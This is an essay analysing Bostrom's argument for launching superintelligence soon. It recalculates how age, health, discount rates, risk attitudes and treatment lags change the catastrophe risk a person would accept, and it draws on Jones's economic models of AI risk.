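# Who gains and who risks most from fast AI: age, health and the gap between AI decision-makers and the public

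## The argument for hurrying, and why age and health matter to it

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Several large companies are trying to build it, and researchers disagree sharply about whether they should and how soon. Most of the dispute concerns the danger that a superintelligent system with the wrong goals might kill everyone. A smaller part concerns the harm of going slowly. Superintelligence might cure most diseases, and perhaps ageing itself, but too late for anyone who dies before it arrives. Some writers conclude that people alive today should accept a sizeable risk of catastrophe to get it soon.

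How good that bargain looks depends on a person's age and health. A healthy 25-year-old can wait much longer for the cures than most 80-year-olds can. The executives, investors and officials who set the pace of AI are not representative of the people whose lives would depend on the result.

### Surgery and roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest recent case for hurrying in his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). It is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom answers that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of age-related and other medical causes, and everyone else now alive is on course to die within decades.

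Bostrom compares building AGI to a bypass operation for a patient with advanced heart disease. He rejects other critics' comparison to Russian roulette, because someone who declines to play roulette walks away unharmed. Without the operation, the patient might live several more months, with a small and slowly rising chance of dying on any given day. The operation carries a much higher immediate risk of death, but success could bring many years in better health. Whether to operate, and when, depends on the patient's attitude to risk, how much they value distant years compared with near ones, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon may soon be available. The last factor represents safety research, which may make the operation safer the longer the patient waits.

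The working paper version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it is "clear" that individual life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version on the discussion forum LessWrong says this is "plausible". That seems more accurate, since the claim depends on superintelligence delivering rejuvenation, which no one can test beforehand. Under that assumption, the tolerable risk is very high, above 90 percent in Bostrom's simplest model.

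The analogy works well for a single patient. It fits fast AI less well because there is only one operation and everybody undergoes it, including people who feel fine.

AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the human-level stage before superintelligence. Bostrom (2026) does not define either term exactly, because he thinks the argument does not depend on their precise boundaries. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defined superintelligence much as above and added that the chess computer Deep Blue did not qualify, because it was clever in only one narrow domain. That paper already listed an end to ageing and disease among the things a superintelligence would probably bring.

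Catastrophe risk, which people in the field often write as P(doom), is the probability that launching superintelligence kills everyone. It is lower than the probability that the system is misaligned (pursues goals its makers did not intend), because a misaligned system might leave some or all people alive. "Launching" is a simplification. Bostrom accepts that AI may spread through the economy gradually, with no single launch date.

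### People alive now, or everyone who might ever live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that catastrophe risk can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A 10 percent chance that everyone dies then counts the same as a certainty that 10 percent of people die. Any one person who doesn't know whether they will be among that 10 percent faces the same gamble in both cases, but the cases are very different for humanity, because in the second, nine-tenths of the population survives and has descendants.

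Whether that difference matters depends on which of two ethical views one holds. On the person-affecting view, a choice matters only for its effects on people who exist now. On the impersonal view, possible future people count as well, so extinction is far worse than the deaths of those alive at the time. The 2026 paper adopts the person-affecting view throughout.

Bostrom made his name partly by arguing from the impersonal view. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he observed that a technologically mature civilisation could spread through the reachable universe and support an enormous number of good lives, so every year of delay forfeits a great many of them. He still concluded that, on this view, safety matters far more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause would last years or decades. If the future runs for a billion years,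 one percent of it is ten million years, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of about ten million years.

The calculation gives a very different answer if it counts only people alive now. The world has roughly 8.2 billion people, so one percentage point of catastrophe risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. About 170,000 people die each day from ordinary causes, or about 62 million a year. A one-point reduction in risk is therefore worth around sixteen months of delay. This estimate is crude because it assumes that everyone who survives to a successful launch gains about the same amount, but no refinement will close the gap between sixteen months and ten million years. Much of the disagreement over timing is about which of these two calculations is the right one.

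*Astronomical Waste* also considers the person-affecting version. Bostrom reasoned that if nobody now living will survive long enough to share in that vast future, extinction would take a few decades from each existing person. That would be a terrible loss, but on a similar scale to poverty and disease, and it would not outweigh every other concern. If some living people might survive that long, they have an enormous stake both in avoiding extinction and in the future arriving before they die. He concluded that person-affecting utilitarians should accept a modified form of the safety-first conclusion. The 2026 paper examines the second possibility in detail and reaches a conclusion much closer to favoring speed.

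The impersonal view sometimes favours speed. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* ended by recommending superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could lower the total risk of extinction by protecting humanity from other dangers, such as weapons built with advanced nanotechnology. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighed such background dangers against the danger of launching AGI and was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles, which is troubling if they are the ones deciding.

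Considering only the people alive now can also leave out some of what those people care about. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the prospect of death affects people's patience, points out that anyone who is not purely selfish can partly hedge against their own death by having children. Extinction removes that hedge. A failed AI launch that killed everyone would therefore differ from a failed operation, which the patient's family usually survives.

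### How far Bostrom stands behind it

Bostrom presents the person-affecting view as one perspective among several. In the working paper, he leaves the impersonal analysis for future work and states that his findings do not by themselves support any particular policy. In a note at the top of the LessWrong version, he warns that other important factors would bear on which timing is best overall, and that the impersonal analysis "might never get done". Replying to a critic in the comments there, he said he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thought it was worth working out because it might be one component of a more plausible view.

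The same critic complained that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's preferences and lets a social planner schedule the operation. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that laying out the tradeoffs can inform it. That is a fair answer for one patient, but it does not settle who should decide for all of humanity.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom does not take the disclaimers at face value. In *Full speed ahead!*, a critical essay of 2026, he calls the one-lens passage "a kind of deniability clause", which would let Bostrom disown reckless conclusions as mere outputs of a calculation. The charge is harsh but has some merit. The abstract of Bostrom's paper likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery without adding "if only existing people count", and the paper sums up its findings in a practical slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth",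 which means moving quickly to AGI and then being ready to pause briefly before full deployment.

People also drop the paper's qualifications when they repeat its argument. Jack Clark (2026) headed his summary of the paper in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter with many readers in the AI industry, with the claim that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the companies building the technology. When the critic on LessWrong predicted that people would quote the paper loosely in favour of acceleration, Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

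The paper supports the claim that if only existing people count, and what counts for them is the length and quality of their lives, then fairly high risks of catastrophe can be worth taking. The question of age and health arises under these assumptions.

### What age and health change

Everybody has the fatal condition in Bostrom's analogy, but people are at very different stages of it. The world's daily death toll implies an average annual risk of death of about 0.75 percent, but hardly anyone's own risk is close to that. For healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, Bostrom gives 0.05 to 0.08 percent, around a tenth of the average. For an 80-year-old in the same countries, the risk is roughly 5 percent. Suppose waiting for a better surgeon would cut the chance of dying in the operation by one percentage point. The 25-year-old could wait about fourteen years before ordinary risks used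 up that gain (somewhat less in practice, since the risk rises with age), the 80-year-old about ten weeks, and a patient with six months to live about two days. All three may agree that having the operation is better than never having it, but each can be right, for their own purposes, to want a different date, because age and health affect when to have the operation more than whether to have it.

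Bostrom also concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He says the same of people who care less about distant years and those less averse to gambling with their lifespan. These last two traits are preferences, which a life table does not contain. Decision-makers and the public can differ in their exposure, attitude to risk or beliefs about AI, but only differences in exposure follow from age and health.

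**Exposure** is what a person stands to lose by waiting and by launching. Besides age and health, it depends on wealth, since someone with a hard life gives up less if the launch fails and may gain more if it succeeds. It arguably also depends on a person's stake in the technology. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain outsized profits and glory, but he sets this aside in his paper. Family matters too, since a grandmother may want a later launch than her own prospects would suggest, for her grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that the young also love their parents and grandparents, so concern for kin may roughly cancel out.

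His worry about exposure is the opposite of the usual one. If the people with influence over deployment are always neither very old nor very sick, they might keep finding it prudent to wait, and each new cohort might delay the launch again. He thinks competition would probably prevent this. The worry is still a useful check on a common suspicion about the AI industry, because it shows that healthy executives who rush ahead must have reasons other than their own age and health.

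Two people of the same age and health who agree on all the facts can still differ in their **attitude to risk**. Bostrom offers a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them at once. The flip leaves average remaining lifespan unchanged, but he expects that few people would take it and that many would still refuse even with a $10,000 bonus. A founder who would take the flip and a customer who would not will disagree about when to launch superintelligence.

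Even specialists hold very different beliefs about how dangerous or useful AI will be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Also in 2023, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists alive, put the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who on one occasion gave a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within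 20 years and on another put the existential risk at more than 50 percent.

Views of the benefits are no more settled. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning. It counts 20 optimistic chains and 16 pessimistic ones on whether advanced AI would protect humanity or replace it. In one optimistic chain, AI carries life to other planets so that no single disaster could end all life.

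Beliefs like these can easily outweigh exposure. An 80-year-old has no selfish reason to hurry if they expect superintelligence to kill everyone and doubt that it would cure ageing in time even if it went well. A 25-year-old who thinks the danger is negligible and the cures are certain has little reason to wait.

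## What timing models imply for the young, the old and the sick

### Launch now or never

The tolerable risk of more than 90 percent comes from a choice with only two options: launch superintelligence today, or never launch it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without superintelligence, and L1 the average number they would have after a successful launch. If a launch kills everyone with probability x, launching gives each person (1 − x) × L1 years on average, while refusing gives L0. Launching therefore increases life expectancy whenever

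x < 1 − L0/L1.

Bostrom sets L0 at 40 years, roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of people now alive (a little over 30). He bases L1 on the assumption that rejuvenation permanently holds everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, 1 in 1,400, which gives an average of 1,400 more years of life. The break-even risk, the catastrophe risk above which launching would shorten a person's expected life, is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

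This result depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. In the comments on his paper, Bostrom conceded that he had picked it somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even at high levels of risk. He also objected to calling a 97 percent risk "acceptable" based on this model, because it leaves out so much. If a successful launch added only 20 years, because the cures did not affect ageing, break-even risk would fall to 33 percent. It would be 67 percent if all 60 years after the launch were also twice as good as life now. So a person who expects AI to cure several major diseases but doubts that it can reverse ageing should start from a break-even risk of about a third or two-thirds, rather than 97 percent.

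### Choosing a date

The more realistic choice is when to launch. Bostrom's timing model weighs the safety gained by waiting against the deaths in the meantime, using five quantities:

- m₀ is the annual death risk before launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent.
- m₁ is the annual death risk after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.07 percent.
- p₀ is the catastrophe risk if the launch happened today.
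- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If each year's work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk, then r = −ln(1 − g), so a 10 percent yearly reduction gives r = 0.105.
- t is the number of years until launch, and t* is the best value of t.

The catastrophe risk at time t is p₀e^(−rt), and a person's expected remaining years are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁.

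The first term counts the years lived before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well, and then by the 1,400 years that follow. Expected life is greatest where its slope with respect to t is zero, which gives

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

If the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less, the best date is today. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the formula gives a delay of eight months. If it starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, the delay is 9.4 years.

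The formula can be rearranged to show that the best time to launch is when catastrophe risk has fallen to a threshold of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, this threshold is 18.6 percent, whether the risk started at 20 percent or 99 percent. If safety work halves the risk every year, the threshold is 3.4 percent, because a short wait makes the launch much safer. If it removes only 1 percent of the risk each year, the threshold is 69 percent. A person who cared only about expected years of life would then accept a launch that would more likely than not kill everyone, because waiting for a safer one would take too long.

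The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and falls slowly. For a 95 percent risk that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom's table gives a delay of 14.3 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found that this figure was an error and that the formula gives 31.4 years.

The same commenter's more important finding is that getting the date somewhat wrong reduces expected life only a little. In the eight-month case, expected life is about 1,120 years. Someone willing to give up a tenth of that for future generations could wait 11 years. Even mild concern for anything beyond one's own lifespan can therefore move the preferred date from almost immediately to the next decade.

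### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom next applies a discount rate of 3 percent, which makes a year of life a century from now worth about a twentieth of a year today. This reduces the 1,400 years to the equivalent of about 33 present years and lowers the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice from 97 percent to 44 percent. He then supposes that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life before it. Finally, he assumes that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, so a decade adds more value to a short life than to a very long one.

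These are the delays from Bostrom's tables when safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life afterwards twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
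| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting justifies a longer wait because it reduces the value of future gains, while the danger of dying soon keeps nearly its full weight. The effect is large when safety improves slowly. If a 50 percent risk falls by 1 percent a year, discounting moves the justified launch from immediately to 29 years from now.

A better quality of life after the launch favors launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if that life were infinitely good, a person with a 3 percent discount rate should still wait while the risk was above 34 percent and falling by 10 percent a year, because a failed launch would forfeit it. A high discount rate favors waiting if life after the launch would be no better than life now, but favors hurrying if it would be much better, because each year of delay postpones the improvement.

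Bostrom accounts for the diminishing value of extra years with a standard formula from health economics, in which x years are worth x raised to the power 0.74. On this scale, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, not 35 times. This fairly mild risk aversion lengthens the delays only modestly, though Charles Jones's economic models of AI risk are much more sensitive to diminishing returns. With all three adjustments, someone who starts from a 50 percent risk waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 20.6 percent chance that everyone dies.

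### A pause near the end

Safety work probably won't progress at a constant rate. Researchers today can only study systems weaker than the ones they worry about. Once AGI exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with the work. Bostrom therefore divides the period after AGI becomes available into stages. In his main scenarios, safety work removes risk at 70 percent a year for about four months, then at 25 percent a year for one year, then at 5 or 10 percent a year for five years, and at 2 percent a year from then on. It removes nearly half of the risk in the first sixteen months.

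These estimates explain the advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before full deployment. If AGI is available today with a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, the best pause is 1.3 years. If AGI is five years away by default and safety work removes 10 percent of the risk each year, a planner who could choose both when AGI arrives and when it is deployed would do better to get it at once and pause for 1.3 years, deploying it 3.7 years before the default date. If the initial risk is 80 percent, the best deployment date is three years after the default date.

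The argument for hurrying to AGI depends heavily on the burst of progress at the start of the pause, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no measurements. The best pauses in his tables cluster at 3.6 months, 1.3 years and 6.3 years, exactly when his assumed stages end. Someone must also be able to carry out the pause. He thinks the least troublesome way is for the leading developer to use up its lead over its rivals, but he puts current leads at only a few months. A pause of 1.3 years would probably need an agreement between rivals or a government order.

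He also considers a developer who doesn't know how dangerous its system is and learns from safety tests. The best plan is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed launch date. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, testing brings the launch forward by two years, because systems that keep passing can be launched sooner. These results assume that the developer delays the launch when a test fails.

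### The same equations at 25, 50 and 80

Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worse off, such as the old and the sick, would shorten the delay for society as a whole. But his equations use a single average person with 40 years left. The calculations below, which are not his, apply his method to three ages. They use rounded US figures for men and women combined, in line with the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, based on 2023 death rates. A 25-year-old has about 55 years left and an annual death risk of about 0.1 percent. At 50 the figures are about 31 years and 0.4 percent, and at 80 about 9 years and 5 percent.

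In the now-or-never choice without discounting, age makes almost no difference, because 55 and 9 remaining years are both tiny next to 1,400. Break-even risk is 96 percent for the 25-year-old (1 − 55/1,400) and 99 percent for the 80-year-old (1 − 9/1,400). Age matters more when the gain is smaller. If a successful launch added only 20 years to each life, break-even risk would be 27 percent for the 25-year-old and 69 percent for the 80-year-old.

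Discounting also gives the young and the old different break-even risks. If each person has a fixed L0 years left to live, those years are worth (1 − e^(−0.03 × L0))/0.03 present years at a 3 percent discount rate, which is 26.9 for the 25-year-old and 7.9 for the 80-year-old. The long life after a successful launch is worth 32.6 to either of them. Break-even risk is therefore 1 − 26.9/32.6, or 17 percent, at age 25, and 1 − 7.9/32.6, or 76 percent, at age 80. Allowing for variation in age at death would raise the younger person's figure by a few points. The young person has much less to gain from the gamble because, at this discount rate, the life they already expect is worth most of what the long life is worth.

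To find the best date for each age, compare launching today with launching in a year. Let P be the current catastrophe risk and m the person's own annual death risk. Launching today is worth (1 − P) × L1 years. Waiting brings one more ordinary year, plus a safer launch for those who live to see it. The safer launch adds L1 multiplied by the year's fall in P. The danger of dying first subtracts m × (1 − P) × L1. Dividing everything by L1 leaves a simple rule. Wait as long as

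yearly fall in catastrophe risk + 1/L1 > m × (1 − P).

Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the safety gained, plus a small credit for the year itself, exceeds the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have gone well. If the annual chance of death, m, is constant, this rule reproduces Bostrom's formula. Its advantage is that m can also rise with age, as it does in reality.

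If launching now carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and that risk falls by 10 percent a year, waiting one year lowers it by about 2 percentage points. An 80-year-old has a 5 percent risk of dying during that year. Multiplied by the 80 percent chance of a safe launch, this makes the expected loss from waiting 4 points, so the 80-year-old wants to launch now. For a 25-year-old the loss is less than a tenth of a point, so the 25-year-old prefers to wait. Each later year brings a smaller safety gain and a higher death risk. For the 25-year-old, the gain and loss from waiting another year become equal after about 20 years, when both are near 0.3 points.

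| Age | Break-even risk, no discounting | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate | Best delay, no discounting | Catastrophe risk at that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 96% | 17% | about 20 years | 2% |
| 50 | 98% | 38% | about 10 years | 7% |
| 80 | 99% | 76% | none | 20% |

On these assumptions, people want an immediate launch from about their mid-seventies. A launch date that suits the other would hurt an 80-year-old far more than a 25-year-old. An immediate launch would reduce the 25-year-old's expected remaining life from roughly 1,330 years to 1,120, a loss of about a sixth. A 20-year wait would reduce the 80-year-old's from 1,120 years to about 50, since only three or four in a hundred 80-year-olds reach 100. But if the launch fails, the 25-year-old stands to lose six times as many of the ordinary years that each already expects.

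A pause after AGI arrives would narrow the disagreement a little. Under the staged schedule, with a 20 percent risk when AGI becomes available and later progress of 5 percent a year, even the 80-year-old would want to wait about four months, because safety improves quickly at first. The 50-year-old would wait four or five years and the 25-year-old about 14. All three could agree on the first few months of a pause, but a patient with six months to live could not.

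### What the average person conceals

Bostrom's formula would miss most of this spread even with a separate L0 for each age. It assumes a constant risk of death, so a person with a life expectancy of 55 more years has a 1-in-55 (1.8 percent) chance of dying this year, about eighteen times the real risk for a 25-year-old. In reality, most people die late in life, so young people face little risk in the first decades of waiting. Under the constant-risk assumption, the best delay for the 25-year-old shrinks from about 20 years to 3.3, and for the 50-year-old from 10 years to zero.

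The assumption also distorts the result for humanity as a whole. At a death risk of 2.5 percent a year, about 200 million people would die in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Using the real death rate of people now alive, which is about 0.75 percent and rises as they age, lengthens the best delay for the world's population in the same example from eight months to around ten years. This calculation keeps his person-affecting standard and his 1,400-year prize. Most of the apparent urgency in his model at moderate risk levels therefore comes from an assumption made for mathematical convenience, not from the number of people dying.

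The age gap also depends on how good life after the launch would be and how impatient people are for it. Applying a 3 percent discount rate to the timing rule changes the best delays only slightly, to about 22 years at age 25 and 11 at age 50. Doubling the quality of life after the launch, without discounting, also hardly changes them. Doing both cuts them to about five years at 25 and three at 50, because people of either age who are impatient for a much better life have a reason to hurry that has nothing to do with dying. So the claim that the young should wait decades is strong only if they mainly want more years from superintelligence, or if they don't much mind when the better years begin.

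The age figures are national averages that include people who are already ill, so a healthy 25-year-old could wait longer. They also come from a period life table, which applies 2023 death rates to the rest of each person's life. If medicine keeps improving, today's young adults will live longer than that table implies. A cohort table instead follows real people from birth until the last of them has died, but there is usually too little data to build one (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*).

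### An argument between two people about twenty years

In a discussion on an effective altruism forum, one participant in their mid-twenties thought their chance of dying from natural causes in the next 20 years was very low. Given how dangerous they believed AI to be, they thought slowing it down would benefit them greatly. They added that they would be much more opposed to slowing down if they expected to die of old age within five years.

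The other participant replied that a typical 25-year-old American man had a 4.3 percent chance of dying before 45, based on 2019 figures. He estimated that AI was about as likely to kill him in the same period. He added that AI would probably also make life much better if it went well, so even on selfish grounds he was not convinced that a pause was worth it. He also asked whether the younger participant had any old relatives they cared about.

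The number surprised the person in their mid-twenties, who then used an AI research tool to estimate their own risk. The result was 1.5 to 3 percent over 20 years, of which chronic illness made up only 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Much of the rest was accidents and suicide, where they thought AI might help but less directly.

Waiting for superintelligence carries some risk even for the young. The average young man has a 4.3 percent chance of dying during a 20-year wait. That figure slightly overstates the added risk, because superintelligence would not eliminate death. At the death rate Bostrom assumes after launch, he would still have a 1.4 percent chance of dying within 20 years. Waiting therefore raises the risk of death by about 2.9 percentage points for the average young man, and by less for a healthy one.

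Even for the young, whether waiting 20 years is worth that risk depends on how much safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe in that time. If the chance falls from 20 percent to 2.4 percent, as in the example above, the young man avoids almost 18 points of catastrophe risk by accepting 2.9 points of ordinary risk. But if it starts at 2 percent and 20 years of work only halves it, he avoids a single point. The person in their mid-twenties raised almost the same case as this second one and conceded that, from a selfish point of view, they could see the argument against waiting. They differed from the replier mainly in how dangerous they thought AI was, since they put their own chance of being killed by it within 20 years above 4 percent.

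### Cures that come too late

In Bostrom's equations, the risk of death drops on the day of a successful launch. In reality, someone would have to develop the treatments, test them, manufacture them and get them to patients. He argues that AI systems just short of AGI are unlikely to lower death rates quickly, because new medicines must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach people around the world. But he doesn't build a similar lag into the period after the launch.

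Even a drug that AI helped to find now takes years to reach patients. Rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for lung scarring, entered human trials in the early 2020s, and results from its Phase 2a trial, an early test of whether it works, appeared in 2025. A drug normally then has to pass a larger Phase 3 trial and a regulator's review, which together usually take several years. Four years from a successful launch to usable treatments would be quick by that standard.

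A four-year lag hardly matters to a healthy 25-year-old, whose break-even risk at a 3 percent discount rate stays at 17 percent. About one in five 80-year-olds would die during the lag, which lowers their break-even risk from 76 percent to roughly 70. For the very ill the lag can be decisive. Consider a patient with an average of six months to live and a constant risk of dying:

| Years from launch to usable treatment | Patient's chance of living to receive it | Break-even risk, 3% discount rate |
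|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 1 | 14% | 90% |
| 2 | 2% | 53% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.03% | 2% |

If cures are instant, this patient should accept almost any risk. If cures arrive four years after launch, the patient should accept much less risk than the 25-year-old, because a launch endangers the months they have left and offers almost nothing in return. Without discounting, the patient's break-even risk at four years would still be 48 percent, but only because a 1-in-3,000 chance of living 1,400 years counts for almost as much as the half-year they can expect anyway, a weighting few dying people would share.

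So the sick do not all have the same interest in speed. An early launch most helps people who are ill or old enough to be in danger soon, but well enough to survive until the treatments arrive. A lag between launch and treatments also gives people with many years left a mild reason to hurry, since they need to be alive when the treatments arrive. With a four-year lag, the 50-year-old's best delay falls from ten years to about eight.

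Superintelligence might shorten the lag considerably. It could design better drugs at the first attempt or predict side effects without a trial, and regulators might let dying patients take treatments early. A stopgap that kept someone alive for two more years could be enough for them to survive the remaining delay. But some of the delay comes from watching how human bodies respond over time, and faster thinking alone doesn't remove that. An argument for launching soon for the sake of the terminally ill needs an estimate of how quickly treatment would reach them.

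### If ordinary medicine gets there first

The now-or-never rule assumes that people who refuse superintelligence will die at the usual ages. Several commenters on Bostrom's paper objected that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence, perhaps with help from narrower AI tools. One complained that Bostrom had modelled safety progress in great detail but never estimated the probability of this alternative.

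Bostrom does consider this possibility. If people became confident that medicine would slow age-related decline by 90 percent within five years, they could put off the launch for 50 years at a risk of death equivalent to less than ten years of waiting today. He also calculates the best pause if the death risk fell to 1 in 1,400 as soon as AGI became available, before anyone deployed it. Starting from a 50 percent catastrophe risk, the pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3 at a 3 percent discount rate, and to 14.9 at 1.5 percent. But the complaint is right that he attaches no probability to any of these cases. He told the commenters that longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the best timeline, that its technical progress has been slow, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

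Nobody has a reliable estimate of a person's chance of living to see medicine deliver the same 1,400 years without superintelligence, but examples can show how much that chance would matter. If a 25-year-old has a 50 percent chance, their expected life without a launch is about 730 years, and their break-even risk in the now-or-never choice drops from 96 percent to 48 percent. An 80-year-old might have a 5 percent chance, which would lower their break-even risk only from 99 percent to 94 percent.

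The timing rule changes in a similar way if medicine has some chance each year of making the launch unnecessary. Waiting then gains an extra benefit equal to that chance multiplied by the catastrophe risk the person would avoid. With a 20 percent catastrophe risk falling by 10 percent a year, waiting would make sense for the 80-year-old only if the chance of such a breakthrough were at least about 9 percent every year. The breakthrough would also have to rejuvenate people who are already old, not just slow their decline.

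Some commenters suggested cryonics, the preservation of a body or brain at very low temperature in the hope of reviving the person later, as another way to reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom thinks there is a fair chance that existing methods already preserve people well enough, but notes that hardly anyone uses them. For someone with months to live, a preservation method they trusted could help more than a faster launch followed by years of drug trials. For the 25-year-old, better longevity research is probably more valuable than cryonics, because they have decades to find out whether it works before they need to gamble on anything else.

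## What economic models say about attitudes to risk

One healthy 40-year-old may accept a catastrophe risk many times higher than another would, even if they agree on all the facts about AI, just because the first cares much more about becoming richer.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones supposed that advanced AI raises economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent but might kill everyone. The highest risk worth taking is about one in three under one standard assumption about people's preferences, and about one in fifty under another, equally standard assumption.

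### What extra consumption is worth

Economists describe preferences with a utility function, which gives a number to how good a year of life is at a given level of consumption. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero and uses

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1.

Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's US average, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ (gamma) sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists call γ the coefficient of relative risk aversion, because it also determines which gambles over money a person will take. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a person is indifferent to a coin flip that would double or halve their consumption. If heads still doubles their consumption, a person with γ = 2 accepts the flip only if tails cuts it by no more than a third, and a person with γ = 3 only if tails cuts it by no more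 than about a quarter.

Jones chooses ū to match what people pay for safety. US estimates value the life of a 40-year-old, who may have 40 years left, at around $10 million. That makes each year worth about $250,000, or six times average consumption of $40,000. He gives everyone this value today, whatever their γ, so people with γ = 1 and γ = 3 would pay the same to avoid a small risk of death. They differ in how much they would gain from being far richer, so "risk aversion" is a slightly misleading name for γ here.

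On this scale, a year at today's average consumption is worth 6 units. With logarithmic utility, consuming 55 times as much raises that to 10, and utility keeps rising without limit as consumption grows. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which stays below 7 however large consumption, c, becomes. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded. A person with γ = 2 who now consumes the average amount can gain at most one unit a year from greater wealth, but would lose six units a year by dying.

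In Jones's simpler model, society decides how long to run the AI, and each year brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent chance of extinction. Another year is worthwhile as long as a year of life is worth less than 10 times a year's consumption, 10 being the ratio of growth to risk. With logarithmic utility, this multiple starts at 6 and reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich. The chance of extinction over those 40 years is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent. With γ = 2, it is best to stop after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 percent, and with γ = 3, after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2 percent.

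These are the risks at which it is best to stop, and they are lower than the highest risks a person would accept. Someone with logarithmic utility would rather run the AI for 90 years, at a total risk of 59 percent, than never run it. The results also depend heavily on the assumed annual risk. If it is 2 percent instead of 1, the ratio of growth to risk falls to 5, which is below 6, so everyone should stop immediately. Jones describes both annual risks as "completely made up".

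His richer model has a single risk, which arrives when society adopts the AI, and it gives a true break-even risk. It assumes that without the AI people would have 2 percent growth and a 1 percent annual risk of death, and it discounts the future by a further 1 percent a year.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (in practice 1.01) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
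| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

For people with γ of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth little risk. With γ = 2, a jump from 6 units to 7 would justify a 14 percent risk if the alternative were to stay at today's living standards forever. But ordinary growth would also bring people closer to the ceiling, which halves the acceptable risk.

### Why longer life is different

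In Jones's model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and raises the break-even risk of a person with γ = 3 from 1.9 percent to 26.5 percent. The ceiling on utility limits how good any one year can be, but not how many years a person can live. Jones says that longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units", since both change how long people live.

Most of the 26.5 percent comes from the extra years of life, whatever the utility function. With a 1 percent discount rate and a 1 percent death risk, the future is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 present years. Halving the death risk makes it worth 1/0.015, or about 67. The extra years alone justify a risk of 1 − 50/67, about 25 percent, for any value of γ. This result depends heavily on the discount rate. The same doubling of life expectancy would justify a risk of 50 percent without discounting, but only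 12.5 percent at a 3 percent discount rate.

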